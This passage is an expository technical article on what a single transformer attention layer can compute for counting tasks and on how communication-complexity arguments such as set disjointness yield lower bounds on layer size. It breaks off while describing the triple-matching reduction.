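# Counting and averaging with one attention layer: what it can compute, what it cannot, and how communication complexity proves it

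## One-layer transformers and two-party communication

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. It passes a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or single letters) through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which combines information from different positions in the sequence, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. Researchers who study the expressive power of transformers ask what a network of a given size can compute with the best possible weights, whether or not training would find them. Some of their most precise results are about networks with a single attention layer, and many of those concern counting.

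Consider the input a a b b a c c d a, which has nine tokens from a vocabulary of four letters. The letter a makes up four ninths of the tokens and occurs four times. The most common token also occurs four times, because it happens to be a, but finding that number without being told which letter to count requires keeping track of all of them. Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) study two of these tasks in *When Can Transformers Count to n?*. Query count is the number of times a given token occurs, and most frequent element is the number of times the most common token occurs.

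One attention layer needs very different resources to answer the three questions. A single weighted average gives the share of a's at any input length. To count the a's, the layer also needs the length of the input. To count how often the most common token appears, the layer must grow at least in proportion to the vocabulary size or the input length, whichever is smaller. The proof of this last result uses communication complexity, the study of how many bits two people must exchange to answer a question when each holds part of the data.

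### The model

Write n for the number of tokens in the input and V for the number of different tokens in the vocabulary, so that n = 9 and V = 4 in the example. A one-layer transformer begins with an input function, which turns each token separately into a vector, that is, a list of numbers. The input function may also use the token's position. An attention head then multiplies the vector at position i by three matrices of weights and so obtains three shorter vectors: a query uᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The output of the head at position i is

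zᵢ = αᵢ₁v₁ + αᵢ₂v₂ + … + αᵢₙvₙ

with the weights

αᵢⱼ = exp(uᵢ·kⱼ) / [exp(uᵢ·k₁) + exp(uᵢ·k₂) + … + exp(uᵢ·kₙ)].

The dot product uᵢ·kⱼ (the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists) is a score for how well token j matches the query at position i. The softmax turns these scores into weights by taking their exponentials, which makes them positive, and dividing by the sum, which makes the n weights add up to 1. Practical transformers also divide each score by the square root of the dimension, but rescaling the weight matrices has the same effect.

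A layer usually has several heads, each with its own matrices, and adds their outputs. An output function then works on each position, again separately. In a counting task only one position, say the last, has to produce the answer. The output function there is the readout, which turns the attention output at that position into a number or a yes or no. This is essentially the model in *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2023). Real transformers also add each position's own vector to the attention output, through a residual connection. The model doesn't need a separate part for this, because a head can place almost all of its weight on its own position and so pass the vector along.

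Five letters describe the size of the problem and of the layer.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | input length, in tokens |
| V | vocabulary size |
| H | number of attention heads in the layer |
| d | embedding dimension: how many numbers each head's vectors contain |
| p | precision: how many bits each number has |

Papers use different letters for these quantities. Sanford and colleagues write N for the length and m for the dimension, while Yehudai and colleagues write m for the vocabulary size. The product Hdp is the capacity of the layer. Each head delivers d numbers of p bits to a position, so H heads deliver at most Hdp bits, however long the input is.

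Theorists deliberately place no limits on what the input and output functions can compute. In a real transformer both are feed-forward networks, and a large enough feed-forward network can approximate practically any function. More importantly, neither function moves information between positions. The input function receives one token and the output function receives one position's attention output, so neither can recover information about another token that attention didn't bring. If a layer can't do a task even with unlimited input and output functions, no real layer with the same H, d and p can do it.

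Positive results, by contrast, depend on the readout, because an unrestricted readout may contain an enormous network. A statement that one layer can do something therefore means little unless it specifies whether the readout is linear (a weighted sum compared with a threshold), a network of fixed size, or unrestricted.

Sanford and colleagues also defend the free functions on practical grounds. They argue that input lengths have grown quickly while the dimension per head has stayed small, and that feed-forward networks are far larger than that dimension. Their example is GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, with n = 2,048, d = 128 and feed-forward networks of 12,288 dimensions. However, comparing 128 with 2,048 leaves out the heads. Hsu (2023), in the talk *Representational strengths and limitations of transformers*, lists 96 heads per layer for the same model. That makes 96 × 128 = 12,288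 numbers per position. At 16 bits each, the capacity is 196,608 bits, 96 times the longest input GPT-3 accepts, so the layer far exceeds a theorem's requirement of a capacity of about n. But if the layer stays the same while the input and vocabulary keep growing, it must give wrong answers beyond some length, and the theorem gives an upper bound on that length.

### Averages and sums

Because the weights are positive and add up to 1, the output of a head is a weighted average of the value vectors. Geometrically, as Hsu puts it, the output lies in their convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains them all. If every value is between 0 and 1, so is the output, however many tokens there are.

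A single attention head can compute the share of a's. If the input function assigns 1 to the letter a and 0 to every other letter, and all queries are zero, then all scores are equal and each of the nine tokens has weight 1/9. The head returns (1 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 1)/9 = 4/9.

Writing the same input twice in a row gives a a b b a c c d a a a b b a c c d a. It has 18 tokens and eight a's, so the head returns 8/18, which is 4/9 again. No choice of queries and keys makes the output change, as long as the input function ignores positions. Both copies of a token then have the same key and value, and the last token, where the readout sits, has the same query as before. Every exponential in the softmax denominator occurs twice, which halves each weight, but every value also occurs twice, so the output of any head stays the same. The readout therefore receives the same vector for both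 inputs and must give the same answer, although the correct counts are 4 and 8. Yehudai and colleagues use this argument to show that without position information a transformer layer cannot count when the input length varies. The layer cannot compute the count of the most common token either, since that also doubles from 4 to 8. The argument does not rule out computing a token's share of the input, because duplication does not change it.

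Before the work on counting, Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019) proved a more general form of this observation, which they called "proportion invariance", in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures*. Without position information, a transformer gives the same output on any two inputs in which every token has the same share. If two such inputs have lengths r and s, repeating the first s times and the second r times gives two inputs of length rs with the same number of each token. One is a rearrangement of the other, and attention without positions ignores order, so they give the same output. Since repeating an input doesn't change its output, the original two inputs must also give the same output.

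More layers do not help either, because equal tokens still have equal vectors after the first layer and the cancellation repeats in the next.

Pérez and colleagues concluded that no transformer of this kind can decide whether a string has an even number of a's. The string "ab" has one a and "abab" has two, but both strings are half a's, so the transformer cannot tell them apart. They also concluded that such a transformer can decide whether a string of a's and b's contains more a's than b's. If each a has the value +1 and each b has the value −1, the average is positive exactly when a's outnumber b's. By contrast, a finite automaton, one of the simplest models of computation, can check evenness with two internal states but cannot compare two unbounded counts.

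The readout can turn a share into a count if it knows the input's length, which position information can supply. Suppose the last token has an additional value of 1 and every other token has an additional value of 0. With equal weights, these values average to 1/n, and the readout can divide the share by 1/n to get the count. For example, 4/9 divided by 1/9 is 4, and for the doubled input, 8/18 divided by 1/18 is 8. Yehudai and colleagues point out that marking the last position this way is enough to remove the difficulty. If the designer of the layer fixes n in advance, the readout can simply multiply the share by n. Even then, inputs with four and with five a's produce shares that differ by only 1/n, so the numbers in the layer need roughly log₂ n bits of precision to keep them apart.

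The duplicated input is a problem only for layers that have no access to the length. The size limits for finding the most common token hold even when n is fixed and every token carries its position, so they must come from limited capacity.

### Two players and a conversation

In 1979 Andrew Yao introduced a model of computation that counts only communication. Alice holds one half of an input and Bob holds the other. They want to compute a function of the whole input, and before seeing their halves they may agree on any strategy, called a protocol. Roughgarden's lecture notes *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) give the rules. The bits exchanged so far determine who speaks next or whether the conversation is over, and each player's next bit may depend only on those bits and that player's own half. The cost of a protocol is the largest number of bits it uses on any input,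 and the communication cost of a function is the lowest cost of any protocol that always computes it correctly.

*Infinite Communication Complexity and KW Games* (Leach, 2026) describes a communication protocol as a binary tree. Each branching point belongs to Alice or Bob, whose bit selects the left or right branch, and the height of the tree is the protocol's cost. The rules for choosing branches can be arbitrary functions because both players have unlimited computing power.

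Yao's model fits a one-layer transformer with unrestricted input and output functions because both allow any computation within a single player or position and limit only the communication between them. Two players who each hold half of the tokens can simulate an attention layer by exchanging roughly Hdp bits. So if they need at least n bits to answer a question about the tokens, a layer that computes the answer must have a capacity of roughly n or more.

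To see which functions require a lot of communication, suppose Alice and Bob each hold a string of n bits, and Bob must know the answer at the end. Here n is the length of one player's half of the input, which changes the results by at most a factor of two. If Alice must know the answer too, Bob can send it to her, which takes one more bit for a yes-or-no answer.

Parity, whether the total number of 1s is odd or even, takes one bit. Alice reports whether her own number of 1s is odd, and Bob combines this with his. To compute the total, Alice sends her number of 1s and Bob adds his. Her number lies between 0 and n, so sending it takes log₂(n + 1) bits, rounded up. No protocol can use fewer, because when Bob's string is all zeros he has to distinguish n + 1 possible totals, which requires at least n + 1 different conversations. The lecture notes *Communication Complexity*, from Columbia University,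 use the same message for majority, whether more than half of the 2n bits are 1s. Bob answers yes if the two numbers add up to at least n + 1. For n = 1,000,000, computing the total or the majority this way takes about 20 bits.

A function with high communication complexity requires an attention layer with large capacity, but low communication complexity does not make a function easy for the layer. Parity is the standard example. Its communication complexity is low, yet Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026) prove in *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* that, with a linear readout, the parity of k bits takes exactly k heads at any dimension and any precision.

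### Set disjointness

Nearly everything else in this field rests on set disjointness, a function that takes a lot of communication to compute. Alice and Bob each hold a subset of n items, and they want to know whether the two subsets share an item. Equivalently, each holds an n-bit string with a 1 for every item in their subset, and they want to know whether some position has a 1 in both strings.

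Alice can send Bob her whole n-bit string, and he then knows the answer. The theorem is that every protocol needs at least n bits.

If only Alice could speak, a counting argument would prove the lower bound for disjointness. With fewer than n bits, she would have to send the same message for two different subsets, and Bob could hold a subset for which the correct answers differ. But some problems need far fewer bits when both players can speak. For example, Alice might hold n bits and Bob a position i, with Bob wanting to know the bit at that position. Alice must send all n bits if only she may speak, but if Bob may speak too, he can send i in about log₂ n bits and she can reply with one. A proof for disjointness has to rule out every such exchange, because players who simulate an attention layer talk in both directions.

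The proof uses only 2ⁿ of the possible inputs. For each subset S of the n items, it takes the input in which Alice holds S and Bob holds the remaining items. The players never share an item in these inputs, so Bob must always answer "disjoint". The claim is that no two of these inputs can lead to the same transcript, the complete record of the bits exchanged.

Suppose that two of them did, one with the subset S and another with a different subset T. Now give Alice S and Bob the complement of T. The rules fix who speaks first. If Alice does, she sends the same bit as when Bob held the complement of S, because her subset is the same and no bits have been sent yet. If Bob does, he sends the same bit as when Alice held T, for the same reason. Since the two earlier conversations were identical, the new one starts as they did. At every later turn, the speaker holds a subset from one of the earlier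 conversations and has seen the same bits as in that conversation, so the next bit matches too. The new conversation is therefore identical to the earlier ones. Roughgarden's notes describe this property of protocols as closure under "mix and match".

When Alice holds S and Bob holds the complement of T, Bob has the same transcript that made him answer "disjoint" when Alice held T, so he must give that answer again. By the same reasoning, he must also answer "disjoint" when Alice holds T and he holds the complement of S. But S and T are different, so some item belongs to only one of them. If the item is in S, then S and the complement of T share it. If it is in T, then T and the complement of S share it. So Bob's answer is wrong on at least one of these two inputs.

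For example, suppose there are two items, S contains only item 1, and T contains both. The complement of S is then item 2, and the complement of T is empty. If Alice holds S and Bob holds the complement of T, they share nothing, as in the two original inputs, so the same answer is still correct. If Alice holds T and Bob holds the complement of S, they share item 2, so a protocol with the same transcript for both original inputs gives the wrong answer.

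So the 2ⁿ inputs need 2ⁿ different transcripts. A protocol that uses at most c bits has at most 2ᶜ transcripts, the maximum number of leaves in a binary tree of height c. Therefore 2ᶜ ≥ 2ⁿ, so c ≥ n.

Complexity theorists call such a collection a fooling set. All its inputs have the same answer, but mixing the halves of any two produces at least one input with the opposite answer. Leach uses this collection to show that the players need exactly n + 1 bits in the worst case when the transcript alone must reveal the answer, which is necessary for both players to know it. The 2ⁿ transcripts described above all mean "disjoint", so the protocol needs at least one more for "not disjoint", but a binary tree of height n has at most 2ⁿ leaves.

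The fooling-set method also explains the gap between disjointness and majority. For majority, take the n inputs in which Alice has k ones and Bob has n + 1 − k, with k running from 1 to n. Each input just reaches the threshold of n + 1. For any two of them, combining Alice's smaller count with Bob's smaller count gives a total below the threshold. The n inputs therefore need n different transcripts, which takes at least log₂ n bits, and Alice's short message shows that little more is needed. Disjointness has a fooling set of 2ⁿ inputs, so it needs at least n bits.

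The argument so far covers only deterministic protocols that are always correct. Some problems that require a linear number of bits under those conditions require very few once the players may use random bits and occasionally err. For example, deciding with certainty whether two n-bit strings are equal takes at least n bits of communication. If both players can see the same random bits, Alice can send the parity of a random selection of her bits, and Bob can compare it with the parity of the same selection from his. If the strings differ, the parities differ half of the time, so a few checks give high confidence for any n. By contrast, disjointness still requires communication proportional to n when the players share random bits and may answer wrongly a third of the time. Roughgarden credits this theorem to Kalyanasundaram and Schnitger and, with a simpler proof, to Razborov, both in 1992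 papers. A size limit derived from disjointness can therefore extend, with a smaller constant, to a layer with randomly chosen weights that answers each input correctly only two times out of three.

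## How one attention layer counts

In query count, the model counts how many times the last token of the input, called the query, appears in the input. For a a b b a c c d a, the query is a and the answer is 4. Yehudai and colleagues give two constructions that solve this task with one attention layer. One keeps a separate count for every letter and selects the query's count. The other, which they call CountAttend, attends only to the copies of the query and computes their number from the attention weights.

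Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024), in *Counting in Small Transformers*, independently found the same two strategies and called them inventory-based and relation-based counting. In their task, the model outputs a count at every position, so the correct output for the example is 4 4 2 2 4 2 2 1 4.

### A tally for every letter

The first construction, the histogram, represents each letter by a vector with a single 1 in it: a is (1, 0, 0, 0), b is (0, 1, 0, 0), and so on. With equal weights, the head returns the average of the nine vectors,

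(4/9, 2/9, 2/9, 1/9).

This is the histogram of the input divided by n. The readout must also select the right entry, so a second head copies the query's vector. It gives a very high score to tokens that match the query, so nearly all of its weight falls on the four a's. Their values are identical, so their average is (1, 0, 0, 0) no matter how many there are.

The layer adds its heads' outputs to get (13/9, 2/9, 2/9, 1/9). The readout of Behrens and colleagues then has one hidden unit per letter. Unit j subtracts 1 from entry j and applies a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. Only the query's entry has the extra 1, and a letter's share never exceeds 1, so the four units give 4/9, 0, 0 and 0. Adding these and multiplying by 9 gives 4.

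The heads need d to be at least V, and the readout needs V hidden units. As with counting a single fixed letter, the construction also needs about log₂ n bits of precision, and division by 1/n if the input length varies. The requirement on d is the hardest to meet because, as Yehudai and colleagues point out, a vocabulary can contain millions of tokens while embedding dimensions reach a few thousand at most.

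### Fewer dimensions than letters

When there are fewer dimensions than letters, the letters' vectors can't all be perpendicular. We can instead give the letters unit vectors that are as close to perpendicular as possible, and estimate a count by taking the inner product of the summed vectors with the query's vector. The accuracy depends on how small the overlaps (the inner products between different letters' vectors) can be.

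Lloyd Welch published a lower bound on them in 1974, and a version of it has a short proof. Write all the inner products of V unit vectors in d dimensions into a V × V table. The diagonal entries are all 1, so the eigenvalues of the table add up to V. At most d of the eigenvalues differ from zero, because the vectors span at most d dimensions. If d numbers add up to V, their squares add up to at least V²/d, and the squared eigenvalues have the same total as the squares of all the entries in the table. The diagonal accounts for V of that total. The remaining V(V − 1) entries therefore have squares that add up to at least V²/d − V, and at least one of them has a square no smaller than the average,

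(V²/d − V) / (V(V − 1)) = (V − d) / (d(V − 1)).

For V = 2d this equals 1/(2d − 1), and it increases with V. So whenever V is at least 2d, some pair of letters has an overlap of at least 1/√(2d − 1) in absolute value.

Now take an input that consists of c copies of one of these two letters, which is also the query, and n − c copies of the other. The inner product with the query's vector is c plus n − c times the overlap. The histogram readout is therefore wrong by at least

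(n − c) / √(2d − 1).

With d = 64, the overlap is at least 0.089. For n = 1,000 and a true count of 500, the answer is off by at least 44.

Yehudai and colleagues give an error of at least 0.25√n for the case where n = d and half of the tokens equal the query. If d stays fixed while the input grows, the worst error grows in proportion to n rather than √n.

The proof applies only to a readout that takes an inner product. With an unrestricted readout, a single dimension can hold a histogram if its numbers have enough digits. If a has the value 1, b 10, c 100 and d 1,000, the nine tokens of the example add up to 1,224, and the digits from right to left are the counts of a, b, c and d. In general, an unrestricted readout can recover all the counts from one number written in base n + 1. That number needs about V log₂(n + 1) bits, roughly as many as V separate tallies, so this method saves no capacity.

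Rounding also lets d fall slightly below V. Behrens and colleagues calculate how far it can fall when the readout has one thresholded unit per letter, and their formula amounts to tolerating overlaps of up to 1/(2n − 3) between letter vectors for inputs of n tokens. For 32 letters and inputs of 10 tokens, the formula allows d = 29, though they could not find 32 vectors in 29 dimensions with overlaps that small. At 18 tokens, it requires all 32 dimensions.

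### Attending only to copies of the query

Instead of using the tally, CountAttend scores each token by the inner product of its embedding with the query's embedding, multiplied by a factor T. A token that matches the query scores T, and any other token scores at most TJ, where J is the largest inner product between two different embeddings. If T is large, almost all of the weight falls on the four a's, including the last token, and each of them gets a weight close to 1/4.

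The readout then needs that weight. The marker that can supply the input's length can also supply this weight. It is an additional value, 1 at the last position and 0 everywhere else, so its weighted average is the weight on the last token. The head returns about 1/4, and the readout takes the reciprocal to get 4.

To see how large T must be, divide 1 by the weight on the last token. The result is the true count c plus an error term from the n − c other tokens, each of which contributes at most e^(−T(1 − J)). The total error is below 1/2, and rounding removes it, as soon as

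T ≥ log(2n) / (1 − J),

where log is the natural logarithm. In the example, suppose that the letters have perpendicular vectors, so that J = 0, and take T = log 18 ≈ 2.9. Before normalisation each a has weight 18 and each of the other five tokens has weight 1. The last token's share is 18/77, and 77/18 ≈ 4.28 rounds to 4.

CountAttend needs far fewer dimensions than the histogram because J only has to be smaller than 1. Yehudai and colleagues use random vectors with entries ±1/√d, whose largest overlap is of order √(log V / d), so d only has to grow like log V. They use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random terms. For V = 50,000, it guarantees that 168 dimensions can keep every overlap below 1/2. The match score for inputs of 1,000 tokens is then 15.2.

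Even fewer dimensions are enough if the scores can be larger. Behrens and colleagues write each letter as a binary code, which takes log₂(V + 1) dimensions, rounded up, plus two, or 18 for the same vocabulary. However, two 16-digit codes written in +1s and −1s may differ in only one digit, which makes their overlap 7/8 and raises the required T from 15 to about 61. Behrens and colleagues also reduce d to 4 for any vocabulary, with scores that grow with both V and n. In principle even V points on a circle would work, but neighbouring points have overlaps so close to 1 that 1 − J is only about 20/V².

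Large scores cause practical problems because attention takes their exponentials, and the exponential of 15.2 is about 4 million. Yehudai and colleagues expect that training with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers may not find weights of the necessary size, even though log n grows slowly.

The output must also be precise enough to distinguish 1/k from 1/(k + 1), which differ by 1/(k(k + 1)). At k = 1,000 the difference is about a millionth, so fixed-point numbers need about 20 binary places. In general they need about 2 log₂ k, twice as many as the histogram requires. Floating-point numbers, which store the leading digits and the scale separately, need only about log₂ k leading binary digits, because neighbouring reciprocals differ by one part in k + 1.

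Counting this way requires the marked token because softmax weights always add up to 1, so a coordinate with the same value in every token averages to that value whatever the input is. Behrens and colleagues give this as the reason relation-based counting fails with softmax attention when no token stands out. Yehudai and colleagues mark the last position, which gives a count for that position only. Behrens and colleagues put a special token at the start of the input, which every position can use. If its score equals that of a match, a token that occurs c times gives it a weight of about 1/(c + 1). In the example, each a would then give it a weight of 1/5, each b or c 1/3, and the d 1/2.

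### Turning 1/4 back into 4

An unrestricted readout can easily compute a reciprocal, but a feed-forward ReLU network has to approximate it. Yehudai and colleagues' construction uses four units for each possible count, 4n in all. They also state that a network with one hidden layer needs at least on the order of n units to compute 1/x with error below 1/2 for every x between 1/n and 1. The proof idea is sound, but this bound is too high, and the correct order is √n.

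The idea is to count linear pieces. A sum of ReLU units is a function made of straight segments, and each unit adds at most one bend. So it is enough to ask how many segments a good approximation needs. Consider one segment that covers the reciprocals of all counts from a to b. The line through the two points (1/a, a) and (1/b, b) is

y = a + b − abx,

and it lies above the curve y = 1/x between them. The gap is a + b − abx − 1/x. It is largest at x = 1/√(ab), where it equals a + b − 2√(ab), or

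(√b − √a)².

The best single line lies halfway between the chord and the tangent parallel to it. Imamoto and Tang (2008) use this fact to find the best approximations of convex functions, including 1/x, by several segments. The line's largest error is (√b − √a)²/2, half the largest gap between the chord and the curve. This error is below 1/2 only if √b and √a differ by less than 1. The segments together must cover the distance from √1 to √n, so there must be more than √n − 1 of them.

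About √n segments are also enough. If the breaks are at the counts 1, 3, 7, 13, 21, 31 and so on, with each gap 2 larger than the last, the square roots of neighbouring breaks always differ by less than 1. This gives 32 segments for n = 1,000, which a network with 32 hidden units can compute. Near a count of 1,000, one segment covers about 60 counts. Three segments are enough for the nine-token example, and at x = 1/4 they give 4.33, which rounds to 4.

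The lower bound of Yehudai and colleagues depends on the claim that, for any k, no segment can stretch from k − 3 to k without exceeding the error limit. The chord from 97 to 100 is a counterexample, since it departs from the curve by at most (√100 − √97)² ≈ 0.023. The inequality in their proof holds only for small k. At k = 100, it would require 99 to be at most 98.02.

Because the hidden layer must grow with n, no network of fixed width can count at every length. But the feed-forward networks in GPT-3, which take in 12,288 numbers per position, have 49,152 hidden units, enough segments for counts up to about 2.4 billion. The errors of the attention weights and of the reciprocal add up, so a careful design keeps each below 1/4. This takes slightly larger scores and about 1.4 times as many segments, which lowers the limit to about 1.2 billion. Numerical precision would become insufficient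 at much smaller counts.

Depth makes the reciprocal cheaper still as n grows, because each further layer can multiply the number of segments instead of adding to it. Telgarsky (2017), in *Neural networks and rational functions*, constructs a deep ReLU network for 1/x on the interval from 1/n to 1 whose size grows only as a power of log n. It uses the series

1/x = s[1 + (1 − sx) + (1 − sx)² + …],

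which converges quickly if sx is close to 1. No single s suits every x between 1/n and 1, so the network contains a version for each of about log₂ n scales and switches between them according to the size of x. It computes the powers by repeated squaring, and the squares by composing a simple zigzag function with itself, which doubles the number of zigzags at every step.

The saving is only asymptotic. The construction's bound on the number of units grows like the fourth power of log₂ n. At n = 1,000 that is about 10,000, before any constant factor, while one hidden layer needs 32 units. Telgarsky also proves a lower bound, which, rescaled to counts between 2n/3 and n, implies that a network with l layers needs at least on the order of n^(1/(2l)) units. One layer needs √n, which matches the segment count, and two layers need at least the fourth root of n. If the width is fixed, the depth must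 grow in proportion to log n. Yehudai and colleagues call this infeasible in practice, which seems too strong, since at a fixed width each additional layer could multiply the possible number of segments by a large factor.

### Readouts that avoid the reciprocal

A language model scores each possible next token instead of outputting a number on a continuous scale, and the token with the highest score is its most likely output. Such a readout can have one output for each possible count, and it never has to compute 1/x. Behrens and colleagues use this kind of readout, which is why their relation-based construction needs only one hidden unit.

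Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm* why classifying the count is easier than producing it as a number. A readout that produces a number has to turn unevenly spaced values into evenly spaced ones, while a classifier only has to find the nearest value. When x is the reciprocal of the true count, their classifier gives each possible count c the score 2x/c − 1/c². At x = 1/4 the scores for 3, 4 and 5 are 0.0556, 0.0625 and 0.0600, so it picks 4. All the weights stay small at any input length, but the classifier needs a stored weight vector for every possible count, and the correct count's lead shrinks as counts grow. The lead of k over k + 1 is the square of the difference between their reciprocals, about 1/k⁴, or a trillionth at k = 1,000.

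Shaffy and colleagues also show that a linear readout can produce the number itself, with no hidden units at all. They study a simpler task, counting the spaces in a text in which all letters count as one symbol, with a special token at the end. The trick is to give the special token an enormous weight. Suppose that it weighs γ times as much as any other token, that each space has the value γ, and that everything else has the value 0. With k spaces among n tokens, the head returns

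γk / (n + γ).

If γ is much larger than n, the denominator hardly changes with the input, so the layer outputs nearly the count k instead of an average. The output falls short of k by kn/(n + γ), which is always below 1/2 when γ = 2n², so rounding gives k. In the nine-token example, adding an end token and setting γ = 162 gives 648/171 ≈ 3.79 for the number of a's, which rounds to 4.

The same method works for query count with a large vocabulary. The head must score tokens by their match with the query, as in CountAttend, and T must be large enough that all the non-matching tokens together weigh much less than one match. One head with a linear readout can therefore solve query count with d of order log V. The suggestion by Yehudai and colleagues that a one-layer transformer of limited size probably can't do the task holds only if size includes the magnitude of the weights and the precision.

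Shaffy and colleagues prove that with softmax attention and a linear readout, γ must exceed roughly n²/4, because otherwise the outputs for successive counts bunch up too much for any straight line to fit them. The special token gets its weight from a score of only log γ, about 14.5 for n = 1,000. But stretching the output back to the scale of the counts takes a factor of γ, which is the product of two vectors' lengths, and each length has to grow in proportion to n. Before stretching, neighbouring outputs are about 1/(2n²) apart, so the head again needs about 2 log₂ n binary places. All of these requirements come from the softmax. Shaffy and colleagues show that if attention adds up the scored values without dividing, a single head can count exactly with weights that don't depend on the length.

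Practical transformers also use layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard length. Shaffy and colleagues find that its effect depends on where it is applied. If it is applied to the embeddings before attention, with no learned rescaling and no learned query and key matrices, every vector has length √d. The scores are then bounded, γ can't exceed e^(2√d), and a linear readout can count only up to a length of order e^√d, however large its weights are. Adding either a learned rescaling or learned query and key matrices removes this limit.

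Normalisation after attention, followed by a learned rescaling, makes counting easier. At fixed d, the largest weight vector needs to grow only like n^(3/4), instead of n without normalisation. Normalisation discards the length of the output vector, but the vector's direction still turns slightly as the count rises. The distortion depends on the square of the counted tokens' contribution relative to the special token's. If that contribution is 0.1, the softmax divides by a number that is 10 per cent too large, while the normalisation divides by one that is only 0.5 per cent too large. The readout therefore needs to amplify the output less.

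### Why communication does not limit query count

None of these limits comes from communication complexity, which can prove almost nothing about query count because the task needs so little communication. Suppose Alice holds the first five tokens of the example, a a b b a, and Bob holds c c d a. If both know that the query is a, Alice sends the number 3, and Bob adds 1 for the a he holds. If only Bob knows the query, he first sends it to Alice, which takes two bits for four letters, and she replies with a number between 0 and 5, which takes three bits. If there are 50,000 possible tokens and Alice holds 500 tokens, the query takes 16 bits and the reply takes 9.

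The total communication is about log₂ V + log₂ n bits, so a communication argument can't prove that the layer needs a capacity Hdp above that order. CountAttend comes fairly close to this with a single head, using on the order of log V dimensions with numbers of about 2 log₂ n bits. The conversation can be short because Alice learns from the query which count to send. In the most frequent element task, no letter is specified, and no such short conversation exists.

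## From attention layer to communication protocol

A communication lower bound limits the size of an attention layer only if Alice and Bob can simulate a small layer by exchanging few bits. Sanford and colleagues built their proofs on such a simulation, and later papers reuse their method. It starts with a problem that requires many bits of communication, usually set disjointness. The prover encodes the two players' subsets as a single input to the transformer, so that the correct answer to the task reveals whether the subsets share an item. Alice takes some positions of that input, Bob takes the rest, and together they compute the layer's output. If they can do this with fewer bits than disjointness requires, the layer must give a wrong answer on some input.

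Both players know all the weights, the input function, and the output function, and each is missing only the other's tokens. How much they have to send depends on which player holds the position that must produce the answer.

### One player holds the query

In the simplest split, Alice holds only the answering position and Bob holds all the others. Alice applies the input function to her token, multiplies the result by each head's query matrix, and sends Bob the H query vectors, which takes Hdp bits. Bob has the keys and values of all his tokens, so he can compute the weights and averages and apply the readout. If Alice's position is included in the average, she also sends its score and value vector for each head, which roughly doubles the message.

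Sanford and colleagues use this split for sparse averaging, in which a token lists the positions to average. The split works only for tokens that hold a lot of information, because Alice can always send the token itself, as in query count. So with a vocabulary of 50,000, the argument can't show that a layer needs much more than 16 bits of capacity. For ordinary tokens, a proof that the required capacity grows with the input length has to give both players a long part of the input.

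### Both players hold part of the context

Suppose the answering position holds a token that both players know, and each player holds half of the remaining tokens. Both can compute every head's query vector, but neither can compute any attention weight alone, because the softmax denominator contains exponentials from both halves. In Sanford and colleagues' protocol, the players therefore compute the denominators first.

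1. For each head, Alice adds up the exponentials of her own tokens' scores and sends Bob the logarithm of the sum.
2. Bob adds the exponentials for his tokens and for the answering position, and sends Alice the logarithm of the total.
3. Alice now knows the weight of each of her tokens. For each head, she multiplies her value vectors by their weights, adds them up, and sends Bob the resulting d numbers.
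4. Bob computes the same kind of sum for his tokens and the answering position, adds Alice's vector to get the head's output, and applies the readout to the outputs of all heads.

For example, take one head with d = 1 and ignore the answering position. Alice's two tokens have exponentials 1 and 3 and values 2 and 6. Bob's have exponentials 2 and 2 and values 1 and 5. Alice sends the sum of her exponentials, 4, and Bob replies with the total for all four tokens, 8. Alice then sends her part of the weighted average, (1·2 + 3·6)/8 = 2.5, and Bob adds his part, (2·1 + 2·5)/8 = 1.5. The result, 4, is the head's output.

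For each head, the players exchange one number in each direction for the denominator and d numbers for the weighted sum, so H heads require H(d + 2) numbers. A layer with 12 heads, 64 dimensions per head and 16-bit numbers requires 12 × 66 × 16 = 12,672 bits. This total would be the same for any input length if 16 bits were always enough for each number.

### Rounding, and heads that share an output

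The players send logarithms because the exponentials can be huge (the exponential of 100 has 44 digits). A sum of n exponentials is at most n times the largest one, so its logarithm exceeds the largest score by at most log n, about 14 for a million tokens. Writing down a whole number as large as log n takes about log₂ log n bits, or four for a million tokens. Sanford and colleagues allow more than enough for this, on the order of p log log n bits for every number the players send, so their theorem contains a factor of log log n.

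In a later paper, *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) showed that the factor is unnecessary as long as p is at least of order log log n. They define a layer as using p bits if rounding its vectors to p bits never changes its answers. They prove that if Alice rounds her numbers to 3p binary places, Bob gets every head output right to p places.

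Their version also needs only one message. Alice divides her weighted sum by her own denominator instead of the total, and sends this average and the logarithm of her denominator. In the example, she sends the average 5 and the logarithm of 4. Bob recovers her weighted sum as 4 × 5 = 20, adds his own 12, and divides by 4 + 4 to get 4. The message contains d + 1 numbers per head.

Letting Alice and Bob send messages in both directions reduces communication if the layer adds the outputs of its heads, as it does in Sanford and colleagues' 2023 definition. Once Alice knows the total denominators, she can add up her partial sums across all heads and send only the result. With 12 heads that each output 64 numbers, the players exchange 2 × 12 + 64 = 88 numbers, or 1,408 bits instead of 12,672. Under that definition, their theorem could be stronger, because their protocol shows that H + d has to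 grow with the input, not just the product Hd. Adding across heads doesn't help with GPT-3, because its 96 heads of 128 dimensions feed into a vector of 12,288 numbers, and Alice would have to send all of them. Under either definition, the number of bits exchanged is at most Hdp, up to a small constant factor, so a size limit in terms of Hdp holds for both.

### Three numbers that add up to zero

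Sanford and colleagues apply the protocol to a task they call Match3, or triple matching. The input is a list of n whole numbers. For each number, the transformer has to determine whether it and two others in the list add up to 0 modulo M, which means that their sum is divisible by M. The three numbers must come from different positions. The paper's definition omits this condition, but the proof needs it. The proof puts a 0 at the answering position, so if a position could count three times, 0 + 0 + 0 would always be a match.

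To encode disjointness, the players use the remaining n − 1 positions for (n − 1)/2 items, with one position per player for each item. For item i, Alice writes i + 1 if she holds it and 1 if she doesn't. Bob writes M − i − 1, which equals −(i + 1) modulo M, if he holds it and 1 if he doesn't. If both hold item i, their numbers cancel and form a match with the 0.

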